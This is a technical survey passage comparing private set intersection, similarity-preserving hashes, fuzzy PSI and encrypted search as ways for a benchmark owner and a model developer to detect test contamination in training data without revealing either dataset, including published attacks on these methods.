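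Abadi and colleagues timed both versions on 50 parties with 524,288 elements each, 30 percent of them duplicates. The faster version took 1,160 seconds and the slower one 7,653, while running ordinary PSI between every pair took 15,974. With ten parties, however, ordinary PSI took 617 seconds and the OPRF version took 1,530. The group design saves time when there are many parties, so A and B would gain little from it.

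These timings come from one machine that ran the parties one after another, with an estimate of how long they would have taken in parallel. The elements were 32-bit integers, and the 50 parties had 26 million of them in total. B has about 38,000 times as many windows. Abadi and colleagues also tested the method on real text, including movie reviews, jokes, haiku and Shakespeare's plays, but with only ten parties and at most 5,000 texts each. Removing the duplicates cut training time by up to 28 percent and improved the models' predictions in most cases. EP-MPD finds only exact copies, though they suggest it could be extended with hashes designed to give similar texts the same digest.

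In both versions, each party learns which of its texts another party also has, and which party that is. This does little harm in deduplication, because the parties are training a model together. In a benchmark check, B would learn which of its training texts are in A's test. The protocol also relies on everyone following the rules. A cheating party or enclave could falsify the result without being caught.

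*FedRW* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses PSI between many pairs of parties at the same time, without an enclave. Comparing two sets of about a million elements took 1.45 seconds, and with 50 parties the whole process was up to 29 times faster than the faster version of EP-MPD. FedRW keeps duplicates but gives them less weight in training, so each party also learns how many times each shared text appears in the other's data.

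That number would be useful to A because Schaeffer and colleagues found that the effect on a score depends heavily on the number of copies. But A could also learn something from it about how B filters its data, since a developer that removes duplicates carefully will have few repeated texts.

### What a perfect protocol still gives away

Even when they work as designed, most PSI protocols reveal how many elements each side entered. B's number of windows closely approximates its corpus size in tokens, which many developers keep secret. A's number gives the approximate length of its benchmark.

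As with the trusted referee, the matches also reveal part of the other party's data, and a party can learn more by mixing guesses in with its real data. For example, A could enter sentences from 500 novels and learn which of them B has trained on.

B can guess on a much larger scale. A billion machine-written exam questions would be hard to notice in a set of a trillion windows. If B received the list of matches, it would learn which of its invented questions had the same wording as A's. A can prevent this by agreeing only to a protocol that gives the result to A alone, but then B has to trust A to report it truthfully.

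### Guessing from counts

A protocol that reveals only the number of matches can still leak which texts match if it is run repeatedly. The simplest attack is to enter one text at a time, so that a count of 1 means the other side has it. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a faster attack. The attacker enters a set of candidate texts, then repeats the protocol with smaller and smaller parts of it. If the count for a part is zero, none of its texts are in the other set, and if the count equals the size of the part, all of them are. The attacker also saves runs by subtraction. If 40 candidates match and 15 of them are in one half, the other 25 must be in the other half.

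In three realistic scenarios, the attacks identified between 2.0 and 72.7 members of the other party's set on average. Prior knowledge made them more effective. In a simulation of Covid contact tracing, an attack that used patterns in who was likely to be infected found 25.9 patients' tokens in 135 runs, 1.5 times as many as the basic attack. A would have similar knowledge about training data, because if one article from a website is in B's corpus, others from the same site probably are too.

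*AnonPSI* (Jiang, Du and Yan, 2023) improves the attack when the number of runs is limited. Suppose an attacker has eight candidates and can run the protocol twice. The first run, with all eight, shows that three match. Entering four candidates in the second run reveals the status of 0.57 candidates on average, while entering two reveals 0.93, because the candidates in a smaller group are more likely to all match or all fail to match.

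A protocol that returns more than a count can reveal which items match in a single run. Falzon and Tang explain how this can happen when the protocol returns a sum. Suppose A and B agreed to reveal the total points that the matching items are worth in A's benchmark, so that A could see how much of a score is in doubt. A could assign its first three items 1, 10 and 100 points. A total of 110 would then mean that the second and third items match and the first doesn't. B could insist that no item be worth much more than the others, but Falzon and Tang also describe attacks that use ordinary values and take more runs.

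### Limits on runs and noisy counts

One response is to limit the number of runs. Jiang and colleagues cite a limit of 15 queries a day as an example of what companies allow, and they designed their attacks to learn as much as possible within such a limit. One of Falzon and Tang's attacks used about 2*k* × log₂(*n*/*k*) runs to find *k* matches among *n* candidates, or about 133 runs for ten matches among 1,000 candidates. After Falzon and Tang reported their findings, the maintainers of Google's code added a warning about running the protocol repeatedly on the same or similar data.

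A and B are in a better position than an advertiser who measures sales every day, because a benchmark check needs only one run for each version of the corpus and a single count reveals little. If A instead receives a list of matches, B would have to limit the number of entries as well as the number of runs, because one run with 1,000 entries tests 1,000 guesses.

B could also withhold the exact count when it is small. Jiang and colleagues write that Apple's PSI system returns a count only when it is above a threshold, which blocks an attacker who enters one text at a time. A threshold would suit A too, since one or two matches out of 1,000 hardly affect a score.

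Another option is to add random noise to the count before announcing it. Differential privacy is the standard way to decide how much to add. It ensures that the announced count would have been almost as likely if any one element had been missing from the set. For a simple count, a common setting shifts the result by only one or two, so A could still tell 5 matches from 50. But if the protocol draws fresh noise each time, A could average it away over repeated runs, so the number of runs must also be limited.

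Some protocols have the noise built in. *Split Count and Share* (2023) describes one that estimates the size of the overlap with a fixed amount of traffic, however large the sets are. B would not have to send 32 terabytes of tags, but the estimate may be too rough when only a few dozen windows out of a trillion match. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) adds noise to the inputs and leaves the PSI protocol unchanged. Both parties add dummy elements from a shared pool to their sets, which obscures the true sizes that the protocol would otherwise reveal. Padding can only raise the count, so A would never see fewer matches than there are. The method assumes that both parties follow the rules.

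Researchers doubt that noise is enough. Jiang and colleagues designed one of their attacks to work with noisy counts, and conclude that PSI alone may not give adequate privacy. One of Falzon and Tang's attacks recovered the other side's values exactly despite added noise, though the noise was small compared with values of up to 1,000. They expect larger noise to help, but suspect that differential privacy may not suit such protocols, because it works best for statistics about large datasets. A's dataset is small, at only 1,000 items.

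Falzon and Tang also discuss authorized PSI, in which a trusted third party approves each element before it can count as a match. An auditor could confirm that A's items are test questions and not excerpts from novels. A would have to show the benchmark to the auditor, but B would not have to show its corpus to anyone.

### What n-grams add to the disclosure

Matching by n-grams makes PSI far more useful on pretraining data, but it also reveals more to A. With whole items, A gets one yes-or-no answer per item. With windows of 13 tokens, A gets 88 answers for an item of 100 tokens, or 88,000 for the whole benchmark. A needs some of this information, such as whether the corpus contains the answer as well as the question. The rest shows in detail which phrases B has trained on.

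Matching n-grams also makes it easier for A to probe B's data for particular works. If the protocol matched whole documents, A could test for a web page only by submitting the exact text that B extracted from it, including any menu or footer B left in. With n-grams, A needs only one distinctive sentence to test for a novel. B would have to allow 88,000 entries for an honest check, and that would be enough to test for tens of thousands of books.

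Noise also protects B less, because adding or removing one document can change as many as 988 windows. Hiding whether a document is in the corpus could therefore take hundreds of times as much noise as hiding a single window, and that much noise could obscure the matches A is looking for.

A may also want to know which windows come from the same document, because the longest single match was the best sign of contamination in Singh and colleagues' tests. If ten consecutive windows of an item match, A can't tell whether B has the whole 22-token passage or several unrelated texts that each contain part of it. B could show which by grouping its tags by document, but then A would learn which phrases occur together in B's documents.

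Grouping can leak information, as a protocol from Meta shows. The protocol matches records that each have several identifiers, such as a name, an email address and a phone number, and reveals some of the hidden records' structure to save computation. *Beyond the Output* (Raguso, Falzon and colleagues, 2026) used this structure to partly reconstruct the other party's records and to tell which of the identifiers entered in the attack belonged to the same record. Limiting the number of runs doesn't prevent this attack because it needs only one run.

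A and B could avoid most of these disclosures by keeping the window matches hidden and revealing only how many items have a match. Protocols like PEPSI can compute functions of the intersection, such as this count, without revealing the intersection to either side. Mahdavi and colleagues designed PEPSI to compare a small set with a large one, but running it on a trillion windows would take much more work than publishing a list of tags once and answering A's requests.

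## Similarity-preserving hashes: finding near-copies from short digests

PSI gives the same result for a near-copy as for an unrelated text. A similarity-preserving hash turns similar texts into similar short digests, so anyone who holds two digests can estimate how alike the texts are without reading either. Developers already use the best-known of these hashes, MinHash, to remove near-duplicates from their own training data.

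### MinHash

MinHash treats a text as the set of its n-grams and estimates the Jaccard similarity *J* of two such sets, which is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a copy of a 100-token item differs from the original in one token near the middle. Each version has 96 runs of five tokens, and they share 91 of them. Together they contain 101 different runs, so *J* is 91/101, or about 0.9.

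To estimate *J*, MinHash applies a hash function to every n-gram in a text and keeps only the smallest result. The function orders the n-grams randomly, so each n-gram in either text is equally likely to have the smallest value across both texts. The two texts have the same minimum exactly when both contain that n-gram, so the chance that their minima match is equal to *J*.

A single minimum is weak evidence, so a digest usually holds a hundred or more, each from a different hash function. The share of minima that agree between two digests estimates *J*. With 100 hash functions and a true *J* of 0.8, this estimate is typically off by about 0.04.

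Comparing every digest of A's with every digest of B's would be slow. Banding avoids most of the work by splitting the minima into *b* bands of *r* rows and looking only at pairs of texts that agree on at least one whole band. A given band agrees with chance *J*ʳ, so the chance that a pair gets looked at is

1 − (1 − *J*ʳ)ᵇ.

With 20 bands of 5 rows, the chance of finding a pair is about 0.9996 at a *J* of 0.8, 0.47 at 0.5 and 0.047 at 0.3. In the previous section, changing every thirteenth token hid an item from PSI on 13-grams. The altered copy still has a *J* of about 0.47 with the original when measured on runs of five tokens, so this banding would find it roughly a third of the time.

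Jaccard similarity is low when one text is much longer than the other. If a web page of 1,000 tokens contains a whole 100-token item, *J* is only about 0.1, and banding will almost certainly miss it. To catch it, B would have to cut its documents into overlapping passages about as long as an item. If a 100-token passage starts every 25 tokens, there are 37 passages per document, or 37 billion in all. If B stores each band as 8 bytes, the bands take up about 6 terabytes, compared with 32 for the PSI tags. MinHash still compares only wording, which is why it caught almost none of the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues confirmed.

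### Hashing embeddings

To look for similar meaning, A and B could hash embeddings instead. Random-hyperplane hashing (SimHash) picks a random direction and gives the text a 1 if its embedding points less than 90 degrees away from that direction, and a 0 otherwise. Each further random direction adds another bit.

A bit differs between two embeddings only if the boundary between the 1s and the 0s falls between them. For embeddings separated by an angle of θ radians, this has probability θ/π, so each bit matches with probability 1 − θ/π. A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, so about 204 of 256 bits match on average. Embeddings at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0, match on about 128.

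At 32 bytes, such a digest is much smaller than the embedding but less precise. The 204 matching bits expected at a cosine of 0.8 typically vary by six or seven, and a cosine of 0.7 gives about 191, so a 256-bit digest can't reliably distinguish the two cosines. A longer digest would be more precise, but no digest can improve on the embedding, and even a cosine above 0.8 doesn't prove that two texts are duplicates.

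### What the digests give away

If B sends A its digests, A can compare them with each other as well as with its own. A could use banding to quickly find which of B's documents are near-copies of each other, and so learn how thoroughly B removes duplicates. With hashed embeddings, A could also group B's documents by meaning and see how large each group is, even without knowing what any group is about.

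A can learn about B's training data by hashing texts of its own. With ordinary hashes, a guess has to match a text exactly, but with similarity-preserving hashes a rough guess is enough. A could hash a few typical chemistry questions and count how many of B's digests are close to them. B could do the same with A's 1,000 digests and learn which subjects the benchmark tests, without recovering any items.

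Companies and researchers have nevertheless proposed such hashes as a privacy measure. Google's FLoC proposal would have grouped web users for advertising by a SimHash digest of the sites they had visited. In *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!*, Turati, Kubicek and colleagues (2023) reconstructed at least 10 percent of the browsing history of 30 percent of users from the digests alone. They also attacked a system that protected records of people's movements with MinHash, and on average narrowed a person's route to a tenth of the possible area. These results show that it is sometimes possible to work backwards from such digests, but they don't mean that B could recover the wording of A's items, because there are far more possible exam questions than popular websites.

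### What a secret key changes

A and B can use a secret key to choose the hash functions or the random directions. Both must use the same key for their digests to be comparable, so the key gives no protection if they send the digests to each other. It helps only if they send them to a third party that doesn't have the key. The third party can compare the digests but can't hash guesses of its own.

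Researchers still propose this arrangement. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) describes a server that would use keyed digests to find patients who appear in several datasets, so that a jointly trained model doesn't count anyone twice. The researchers could not test this step because their data contained no names or similar details.

The arrangement fails if the third party gets the key, which either A or B could give it. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), on the choices open to the Australian Bureau of Statistics, notes that the usual kind of digest adds little protection once someone knows the key. In the OPRF protocol, by contrast, only B holds the key, and B can limit how many guesses A makes.

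Even if the key stays secret, the third party can see how similar the digests are, because it needs the similarities to find matches. It can compare every pair of digests, including pairs that both come from B's corpus. Research on medical and government records shows that an attacker can exploit these similarities.

### Attacks on encoded names

Hospitals and statistics offices often need to find the same person in two databases without showing each other the names, which may be misspelled. Privacy-preserving record linkage does this with keyed digests and a third party. *Breaking BAD?* (Armknecht and Schäfer, 2026) lists uses in Switzerland, Germany and Australia, and one in Brazil that linked the records of about 114 million citizens.

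The usual digest is a Bloom filter, a row of perhaps 1,000 bits that all start at 0. The data holder splits a name into pairs of letters, so "JonDoe" becomes Jo, on, nD, Do and oe. For each pair, the data holder uses keyed hash functions to pick 10 or 20 positions and sets those bits to 1. Similar names share most of their letter pairs and therefore most of their 1s.

The weakness is that a given letter pair always sets the same bits. Kroll and Steinmetzer exploited this in *Automated Cryptanalysis of Bloom Filter Encryptions of Health Records* (2014). Their program found the bit patterns that single letter pairs produce, matched each pattern to its letter pair, then rebuilt the names using lists of common ones. The table shows the results of this and other early attacks, which Vidanage, Christen and colleagues summarized in *A Graph Matching Attack on Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* (2020).

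| Method attacked | Data | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom filters of surnames | 7,580 German surnames | the 934 most frequent |
| Bloom filters combining several details | 100,000 filters | 44% of values |
| Bloom filters, settings unknown to the attacker | 220,000 filters | about 35,000 values, some only in part |
| Bloom filters, key known to the attacker | nearly 470,000 US voter records | 77% of values |
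| Ordinary keyed hashes plus a table of similarities | over 390,000 records | up to 93% |

The last row is the most worrying for A and B. The UK's Office for National Statistics had proposed that method, which used ordinary keyed hashes and listed the similarities separately. The hashes had no revealing bit patterns, and the attack worked from the similarities.

Vidanage and colleagues turned this idea into an attack on any method that lets someone calculate similarities. The attacker has the encoded database and a plain-text database of roughly the same people, but no key. They draw a graph of each database, with a point for every record and a line between any two similar records. They then describe each point by its surroundings, such as how many neighbors it has and how close they are. Someone named Smith, for example, might have hundreds more close neighbors than someone with a rare name.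 The attacker pairs the points in one graph with the points in the other whose surroundings match best.

The tests of the attack used data on 1,317 Titanic passengers, 25,343 invented people from a European census exercise and 100,000 voters in North Carolina. When the digests encoded first and last names, and the attack corrected for the way each method distorts similarities, it correctly identified 39.8 percent of the invented people from Bloom filters, 55.1 percent from a keyed form of MinHash and 58.8 percent from two-step hashing. Without the correction, it still identified 54.0 percent from the MinHash digests but only 21.5 percent from the Bloom filters, because MinHash distorts similarities least. Preserving similarities accurately makes a hash better at finding near-copies, but it also helps the attacker.

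### When the graph attack fails

In all three tests, the attacker had a plain-text record for every encoded person. Heng, Armknecht and colleagues (2022), in *On the effectiveness of graph matching attacks against privacy-preserving record linkage*, argue that this is rare in practice. They repeated the attack on Bloom filters of 4,000 people chosen at random from the invented census and varied the overlap between the two databases. With complete overlap, every match they checked was correct. Below 90 percent overlap, there were no correct matches, even in the best of 400 runs. Among people from the same neighborhood, who often share a surname and a street, the attack still had some success at 88 percent overlap.

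The graph attack also failed when one database was a small subset of the other. Adding 25 percent fake records to the encoded database cut the attack's success rate from 100 percent to zero. Heng and colleagues conclude that graph attacks are no reason to give up Bloom filters.

Armknecht, who worked on that study, has since become more critical. He and Schäfer write that all but one of the standard encodings were already known to be vulnerable to graph attacks and should no longer be considered secure. The exception was a Bloom filter with an extra scrambling step, which they then broke. At the recommended settings, their attack identified 905 of 1,000 people, compared with 2 for the older graph attack. At other settings, their attack reached 91.6 percent.

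The new attack looks in both databases for groups of records whose digests nearly cancel out when combined, and uses these groups to draw the graphs. For example, in the group Anna Smith, Anna Jones, Ben Smith and Ben Jones, nearly every letter pair occurs an even number of times, so combining the four digests in a way that cancels repeated bits leaves almost nothing. The standard test data did not contain enough of these groups, so Armknecht and Schäfer had to build a dataset from 40 first names, 25 surnames and two cities. The figure of 905 is therefore evidence that the scrambling can fail, but it doesn't measure how often it would fail on real records.

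Armknecht and Schäfer propose a replacement, SAUL, which makes all dissimilar records look about equally far apart, so that only similar pairs stand out. In typical name databases, fewer than 0.5 percent of pairs are even moderately similar. Neither graph attack did better than guessing against SAUL at the recommended setting. On the invented census, SAUL matched records slightly less accurately than plain Bloom filters, scoring 97.7 percent against 99 percent on a combined measure of missed and false matches. But Armknecht and Schäfer have no proof that SAUL is secure. It still reveals how close the similar records are, and they leave open whether any such method can avoid leaking information.

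Random noise has not solved the problem either. Ziyad, Christen and colleagues (2026), in *The use of differential privacy for privacy-preserving record linkage*, flipped some of the bits in Bloom filters of North Carolina voters' names. With 10 or 20 percent flipped, a basic attack still recovered the 20 most frequent first names and the 20 most frequent surnames. With half flipped, one of the two methods they tested found no correct matches. The basic attack recovered nothing from filters that combined names with a street address and a zip code, even without noise.

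A more promising defense is to use different keys for different groups of records. According to *Developing realistic attack models for privacy preserving record linkage*, a project report from the DFG, Germany's main research funder, this makes attacks much less successful. A and B could use a separate key for each subject, but they would then miss any copy they had filed under different subjects.

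### What this means for training text

Most of these experiments used names and addresses. Whole evaluation items are longer and rarely repeat, so attacks that rely on common values should work less well on them. But *Embedding based Encoding Scheme for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage* (2025) also ran a graph attack on bibliographic records, and Bloom filters gave the least privacy of the methods it tested. Its own method protected short records better than long ones.

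To attack B's digests, the third party would need plain text that overlaps heavily with B's corpus. It could download Common Crawl, but B probably uses only a filtered part of it and adds data from elsewhere. Heng and colleagues' attacks failed in a similar case, so the published graph attack would probably fail on B's corpus too, though a stronger attack might succeed. B could also add fake documents, but adding 25 percent would mean creating 250 million of them.

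A's unpublished items are in no public database, so the third party couldn't identify them directly. But if it identified some of B's documents, it would know which public texts A's items resemble, which could reveal what the items are about.

### Property-preserving hashing

People can also fool similarity-preserving hashes. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar, 2025) discusses this problem for images. Companies such as Microsoft and Meta use these hashes to recognize known images, and attackers can evade them with changes too small to see. Similarly, a developer that knew the hash functions could reword a copied test item slightly until its digest no longer matched.

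MinHash and random-hyperplane hashing are reliable only for texts that nobody has chosen to cause wrong results. Property-preserving hashing is a cryptographic method designed to prevent such attacks. It answers a yes-or-no question about two inputs, such as whether two strings of bits differ in at least *t* places. One function compresses each input into a digest, and a second procedure works out the answer from the two digests. The strongest version is robust, meaning that even someone who knows the compressing function in full and has any realistic amount of computing power has only a negligible chance of finding two inputs for which the answer is wrong.

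The table lists the main constructions, as described by Asghar and colleagues and in *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2021). Hamming distance is the number of places in which two strings differ. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between matching entries in two lists of numbers. The inputs have length *n*, and λ is a security setting, often 128.

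| Construction | Question it answers | Digest length in bits | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan, 2019 | Is the Hamming distance very small or large? | a fixed fraction of the input | no guarantee in between |
| Fleischhacker and Simkin, 2021 | Is the Hamming distance at least *t*? | about *t*λ | slow, and relies on a new, little-studied assumption |
| Fleischhacker and colleagues | Is the Hamming distance at least *t*? | about *t*λ², ignoring smaller factors | longer digests |
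| Asghar and colleagues | Is a version of the ℓ1 distance below a threshold *t*? | *t* × log₂(*n*) | robust against only one kind of error |

Asghar and colleagues' method never reports two close inputs as far apart, which prevents evasion. But it may report two distant inputs as close, and someone might be able to construct such a pair.

### Robust does not mean hidden

Robustness means that the answers stay correct under attack, but a robust hash's digest may still reveal the input. Asghar and colleagues list hiding the input as a separate requirement, and for their own method they offer only some evidence that recovering the input would take too much computation.

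Fleischhacker and colleagues' construction shows the difference. It first turns a string of bits into a set, with one element recording the position and value of each bit. It then adds a code for each element to several cells of a small table, which is the digest. Subtracting one digest from another cancels everything the two inputs have in common. If few differences remain, some cells contain the code of a single element. The procedure identifies that element, removes it from the other cells, and repeats until the table is empty. Finally, it counts the elements it has found.

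The procedure therefore finds exactly where two similar inputs differ before it returns yes or no. Anyone who can hash a close guess at a hidden input can use those differences to correct the guess and recover the whole input.

Other constructions may not reveal the differences directly, but a yes-or-no answer is enough for a similar attack. Asghar and colleagues describe the argument, which comes from earlier work by Holmgren and colleagues. Suppose the digests show whether two strings differ in at most *t* places, and someone has a guess that differs from the hidden string in exactly *t*. If they flip one bit of the guess, the answer stays yes if that bit was wrong and becomes no if it was correct, so testing each bit separately reveals the entire string.

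The same argument limits how short a digest can be. A random guess is far more likely to be exactly *t* places away from the hidden string than to be the string itself. The digest makes the two equally useful, so it improves the odds of recovering the string by a factor equal to the number of ways to choose *t* places out of *n*. A digest of *m* bits can improve the odds by a factor of at most 2ᵐ, so it needs at least

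*m* ≥ log₂(number of ways to choose *t* places out of *n*).

Suppose A and B wanted robust answers about their 256-bit embedding digests, with a threshold of 52 differing bits, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.8. The new digest would need at least 182 bits, making it at most about 29 percent shorter than the old one. According to Asghar and colleagues, existing methods for Hamming distance need around *t* × log₂(*n*) bits, which here is 416. Property-preserving hashing saves space only when the inputs are long and few differences are permitted.

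The available distances also suit text poorly. Hamming distance compares strings position by position, so inserting one word near the start of an item shifts everything after it and makes the two versions look unrelated. Neither Hamming nor ℓ1 distance measures the angle between embeddings. The ℓ1 distance bounds the Euclidean distance, but for 1,024-dimensional embeddings the upper bound is 32 times the lower bound.

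Speed is another obstacle. Asghar and colleagues' method took 0.08 seconds to compare two small grayscale images when the pixel values differed by up to 1 percent. At that rate, comparing A's 1,000 items with B's billion documents one pair at a time would take about 2,500 years on one machine.

A yes-or-no answer may not keep the distance secret either. Zhao (2025) points out in *Privacy-Preserving Hamming Distance Computation with Property-Preserving Hashing* that someone who can ask about different thresholds can find the distance by halving the range of possible values each time. For two 256-bit strings, nine correct answers are enough. To prevent this and the guessing attacks, A and B would have to hide the digests from whoever compares them, for example by comparing them under homomorphic encryption.

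## Matching within a distance while hiding the distances themselves

With most of the hashes in the previous section, whoever compares two digests can see how similar they are, and the attacks used those similarities. Fuzzy PSI avoids this by testing only whether two elements lie within a set distance. Each party turns its texts into points, such as embeddings, and the two agree on a distance δ. *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the result so that the receiver learns which of the sender's points lie within δ of at least one of its own, and the sender gets no result.

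For embeddings scaled to length 1, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance follows from the cosine similarity:

distance = √(2 − 2 × cosine).

A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to a distance of about 0.63, and a cosine similarity of 0.5 to a distance of 1. Suppose A is the receiver, the distance threshold δ is 0.63, and B has texts at distances of 0.3, 0.9 and 1.2 from one of A's items. A learns that the first text matches, but not that the second is closer than the third. Under Hao and colleagues' definition, A also receives the embedding of the matching text, so it can calculate that text's distance. Other protocols return only a yes or no for each pair.

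### Finding candidates, then testing them

Most fuzzy PSI protocols first find the pairs of points that might match, then test each of those pairs privately. This avoids testing each of A's points against each of B's, where the number of tests is the product of the set sizes, or a trillion for two sets of a million points.

When the points have few dimensions, the first stage can use a grid of cells with sides of 2δ. In two dimensions, a circle of radius δ around one of A's points reaches into at most four cells, so B's points in all other cells can't match. But each added dimension doubles the maximum number of cells within reach, to 256 in eight dimensions. In 1,024 dimensions, a common size for text embeddings, that number has 309 digits. When each party held 262,144 points, Hao and colleagues' grid protocol sent 122 megabytes in two dimensions, 372 megabytes in four and 6.5 gigabytes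 in eight.

For points with more dimensions, protocols can take one coordinate at a time. Hao and colleagues build on an earlier method of this kind, which tests a pair of points roughly like this if B is the sender:

1. For each coordinate of its point, B takes the interval from δ below to δ above and picks a random number for it.
2. A looks up its own coordinate using a variant of the OPRF. If the coordinate lies in B's interval, A gets B's random number. Otherwise it gets an unrelated one.
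3. Each side adds up its numbers for all the coordinates, and a further protocol tells A whether the two sums are equal.

Apart from a negligible chance of coincidence, the sums are equal only if every coordinate of A's point is within δ of B's. Two points can pass this test and still be more than δ apart in a straight line, so the Euclidean version runs another private check on the pairs that pass.

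B can enter binary prefixes instead of every number in an interval. For example, the numbers from 8 to 15 are exactly the four-digit binary numbers that start with 1, so one prefix can stand for all eight. An interval of 2,049 numbers needs at most 12 prefixes. Hao and colleagues cut the traffic from 11.2 gigabytes to 0.2 by using prefixes, with 4,096 points on each side, 64 dimensions and a δ of 1,024.

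### What the fast protocols assume

The coordinate method fails if the intervals around two of B's points overlap, because B can't assign two random numbers to the same value. It also leaks information if two of A's points fall into the same interval, because A then gets the same random number twice and learns that both points partly match one of B's. Hao and colleagues therefore assume that the intervals around each party's points never overlap in any dimension.

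*Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) makes the weaker assumption that each point has at least one dimension in which its interval overlaps with no other point's. Its variant of the OPRF splits every result into two random-looking shares and gives one to each party, so neither can see whether any individual coordinate matched.

Both protocols are fast. In the largest test of Yang and colleagues' protocol, published in April, each side had 65,536 points with 16 dimensions. The test took 50 seconds and 5.5 gigabytes of traffic, while an earlier protocol based on homomorphic encryption took 3,151 seconds. Hao and colleagues' protocol, published in August, compared 262,144 points on each side, with 64 dimensions, in 110 to 245 seconds depending on δ, and sent 6.8 to 13.1 gigabytes. In both cases, one machine ran both parties over a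 simulated 10-gigabit network. Both protocols protect only against honest-but-curious parties, and Yang and colleagues write that it is unclear how to protect against cheating parties without losing much of the speed.

The running time and traffic of Hao and colleagues' method grow in proportion to the number of points and dimensions. If that continued to hold, comparing A's 1,000 items with B's billion documents, using 1,024-dimensional embeddings, would take one to three months on the same machine and use 200 to 400 terabytes of traffic, which large developers could afford.

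The assumptions are a bigger obstacle, because text embeddings don't satisfy them. In a 1,024-dimensional embedding of length 1, a typical coordinate is about 0.03 from zero. To match texts with a cosine of 0.8, each interval would have to extend 0.63 in both directions, so nearly all the intervals would overlap in every dimension. B's corpus also contains near-copies, whose intervals would overlap even with a much smaller δ. Yang and colleagues say that choosing suitable settings for real data remains difficult, and that nobody has measured how inaccurate the results become when the data break the assumptions.

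### Comparing every pair

*xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) presents a system that assumes nothing about how the data are spread out. The system is designed for aid organizations that want to find people registered with more than one of them. The records often contain misspelled names and approximate dates of birth, so exact PSI would miss many duplicates. A leak could endanger vulnerable people. Each organization uses a similarity-preserving hash to convert each record into a 511-bit string, and two records match if their strings differ in at most 132 bits.

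The matching protocol, otFPSI, tests every pair of strings using oblivious transfer, in which one party offers several messages and the other picks one. The first party doesn't find out which message the other picked, and the second can't read the rest.

1. B picks a random number for each position, say 3, 7, 2 and 5. For each position it offers A two messages, one for each value A's bit could have. The message for the value that equals B's own bit is the random number, and the other message is that number plus 1.
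2. A picks the messages for its own bits and gets 3, 7, 3 and 5, which add up to 18.
3. B's random numbers add up to 17. The difference between the sums, 1, is the number of places in which the strings differ, but neither party knows both sums.
4. B draws up a table that gives the answer, yes or no, for every sum A could have. A picks the entry for 18 by another oblivious transfer.

A learns whether the strings match but not how many bits differ, and B learns nothing. (The real protocol keeps only the remainders after dividing by a fixed number, so that A's sum gives nothing away.)

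The protocol takes the same amount of work at any threshold, which matters for text. If the strings came from random-hyperplane hashing of embeddings, 132 differing bits would correspond to a cosine of about 0.69. Most earlier protocols for bit strings work only with much stricter thresholds. One assumes that any two strings either match or differ in more than three times as many bits as the threshold allows. With a threshold of a quarter of the bits, unrelated strings would have to differ in more than three-quarters of their bits. Three strings can't all be that far apart, because at every position at least two of them have the same bit.

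Local offices of aid organizations may have poor internet connections, so xDup moves the work to two servers at the organizations' headquarters. Each server holds a random-looking half of every string, and neither can read the records unless they collude. Rausch and colleagues estimate that checking 2,048 new records against 131,072 stored ones would take 179 minutes and 456 GiB of traffic. A variant that sends less data would take 359 minutes and 179 GiB. An older system would have needed more than 10 days.

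| Protocol | Points compared | Size of a point | Time | Traffic | Assumption about the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 65,536 with 65,536 | 16 dimensions | 50 s | 5.5 GB | no overlap in at least one dimension |
| Hao and colleagues | 262,144 with 262,144 | 64 dimensions | 110–245 s | 6.8–13.1 GB | no overlap in any dimension |
| xDup (estimates) | 2,048 with 131,072 | 511 bits | 179 or 359 min | 456 or 179 GiB | none |

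B's billion documents are almost 4,000 times as many as the largest set in the table. But A and B could run otFPSI, which is about five times faster than the variant with less traffic, directly between themselves without the two servers. Run this way, comparing one string with 1,048,576 others took 15.6 seconds and 649 MiB on a gigabit connection. At that rate, the trillion pairs of A's items and B's documents would take about 170 days on a single core, or about four hours on a thousand. They would also need about 650 terabytes of traffic, which would take six days to send at 10 gigabits per second.

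Comparing every pair is less wasteful than it sounds because A has only 1,000 items. If B cut each document into 37 overlapping passages, as in the MinHash example, the traffic would rise to 24 petabytes.

Accuracy is harder to maintain at this scale. On synthetic records, xDup missed 0.57 percent of the duplicates and wrongly flagged 0.098 percent of the new registrations. (Rausch and colleagues also tried a less demanding method, similarity-preserving hashes with exact PSI, but it found only 86.5 percent of the duplicates.) The number of wrong flags grows with the number of pairs. If accidental matches were as common between A's items and B's documents as between these records, there would be about 7,500 of them. Real texts could produce many more, since thousands of documents may cover the same subject as an item without duplicating it.

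### Searching under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets someone calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In one older scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. Fully homomorphic schemes support both addition and multiplication, which is enough for any calculation. Each encrypted number contains a little random noise that protects it, but the noise grows with every operation and can eventually make the result impossible to decrypt correctly. A step called bootstrapping reduces the noise, but it is slow. In a fast scheme that encrypts single bits, bootstrapping takes up to 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and every logic gate requires it. The computer doing the work also can't skip steps based on intermediate results, because it can't read them.

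*MatcHEd*, by Shokri, Gouert and Tsoutsos, uses such a scheme to look for plagiarism in encrypted documents. A client encrypts the documents and uploads them to a server, which computes their MinHash digests and compares them without decrypting anything. The usual hash functions for MinHash are very slow under encryption, so *MatcHEd* introduces one built from additions, rotations and simple bit operations. The server learns only how large the documents are.

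This would be too slow for A and B. Checking whether two 32-bit numbers are equal takes 63 logic gates, so comparing two digests of 100 numbers each could take about a minute on one core, and there are a trillion pairs to compare. The server couldn't save work with banding either, because the encryption hides which bands agree. The design also assumes a single client who owns all the documents and holds the key. If A held the key, it could decrypt B's documents as well as its own items.

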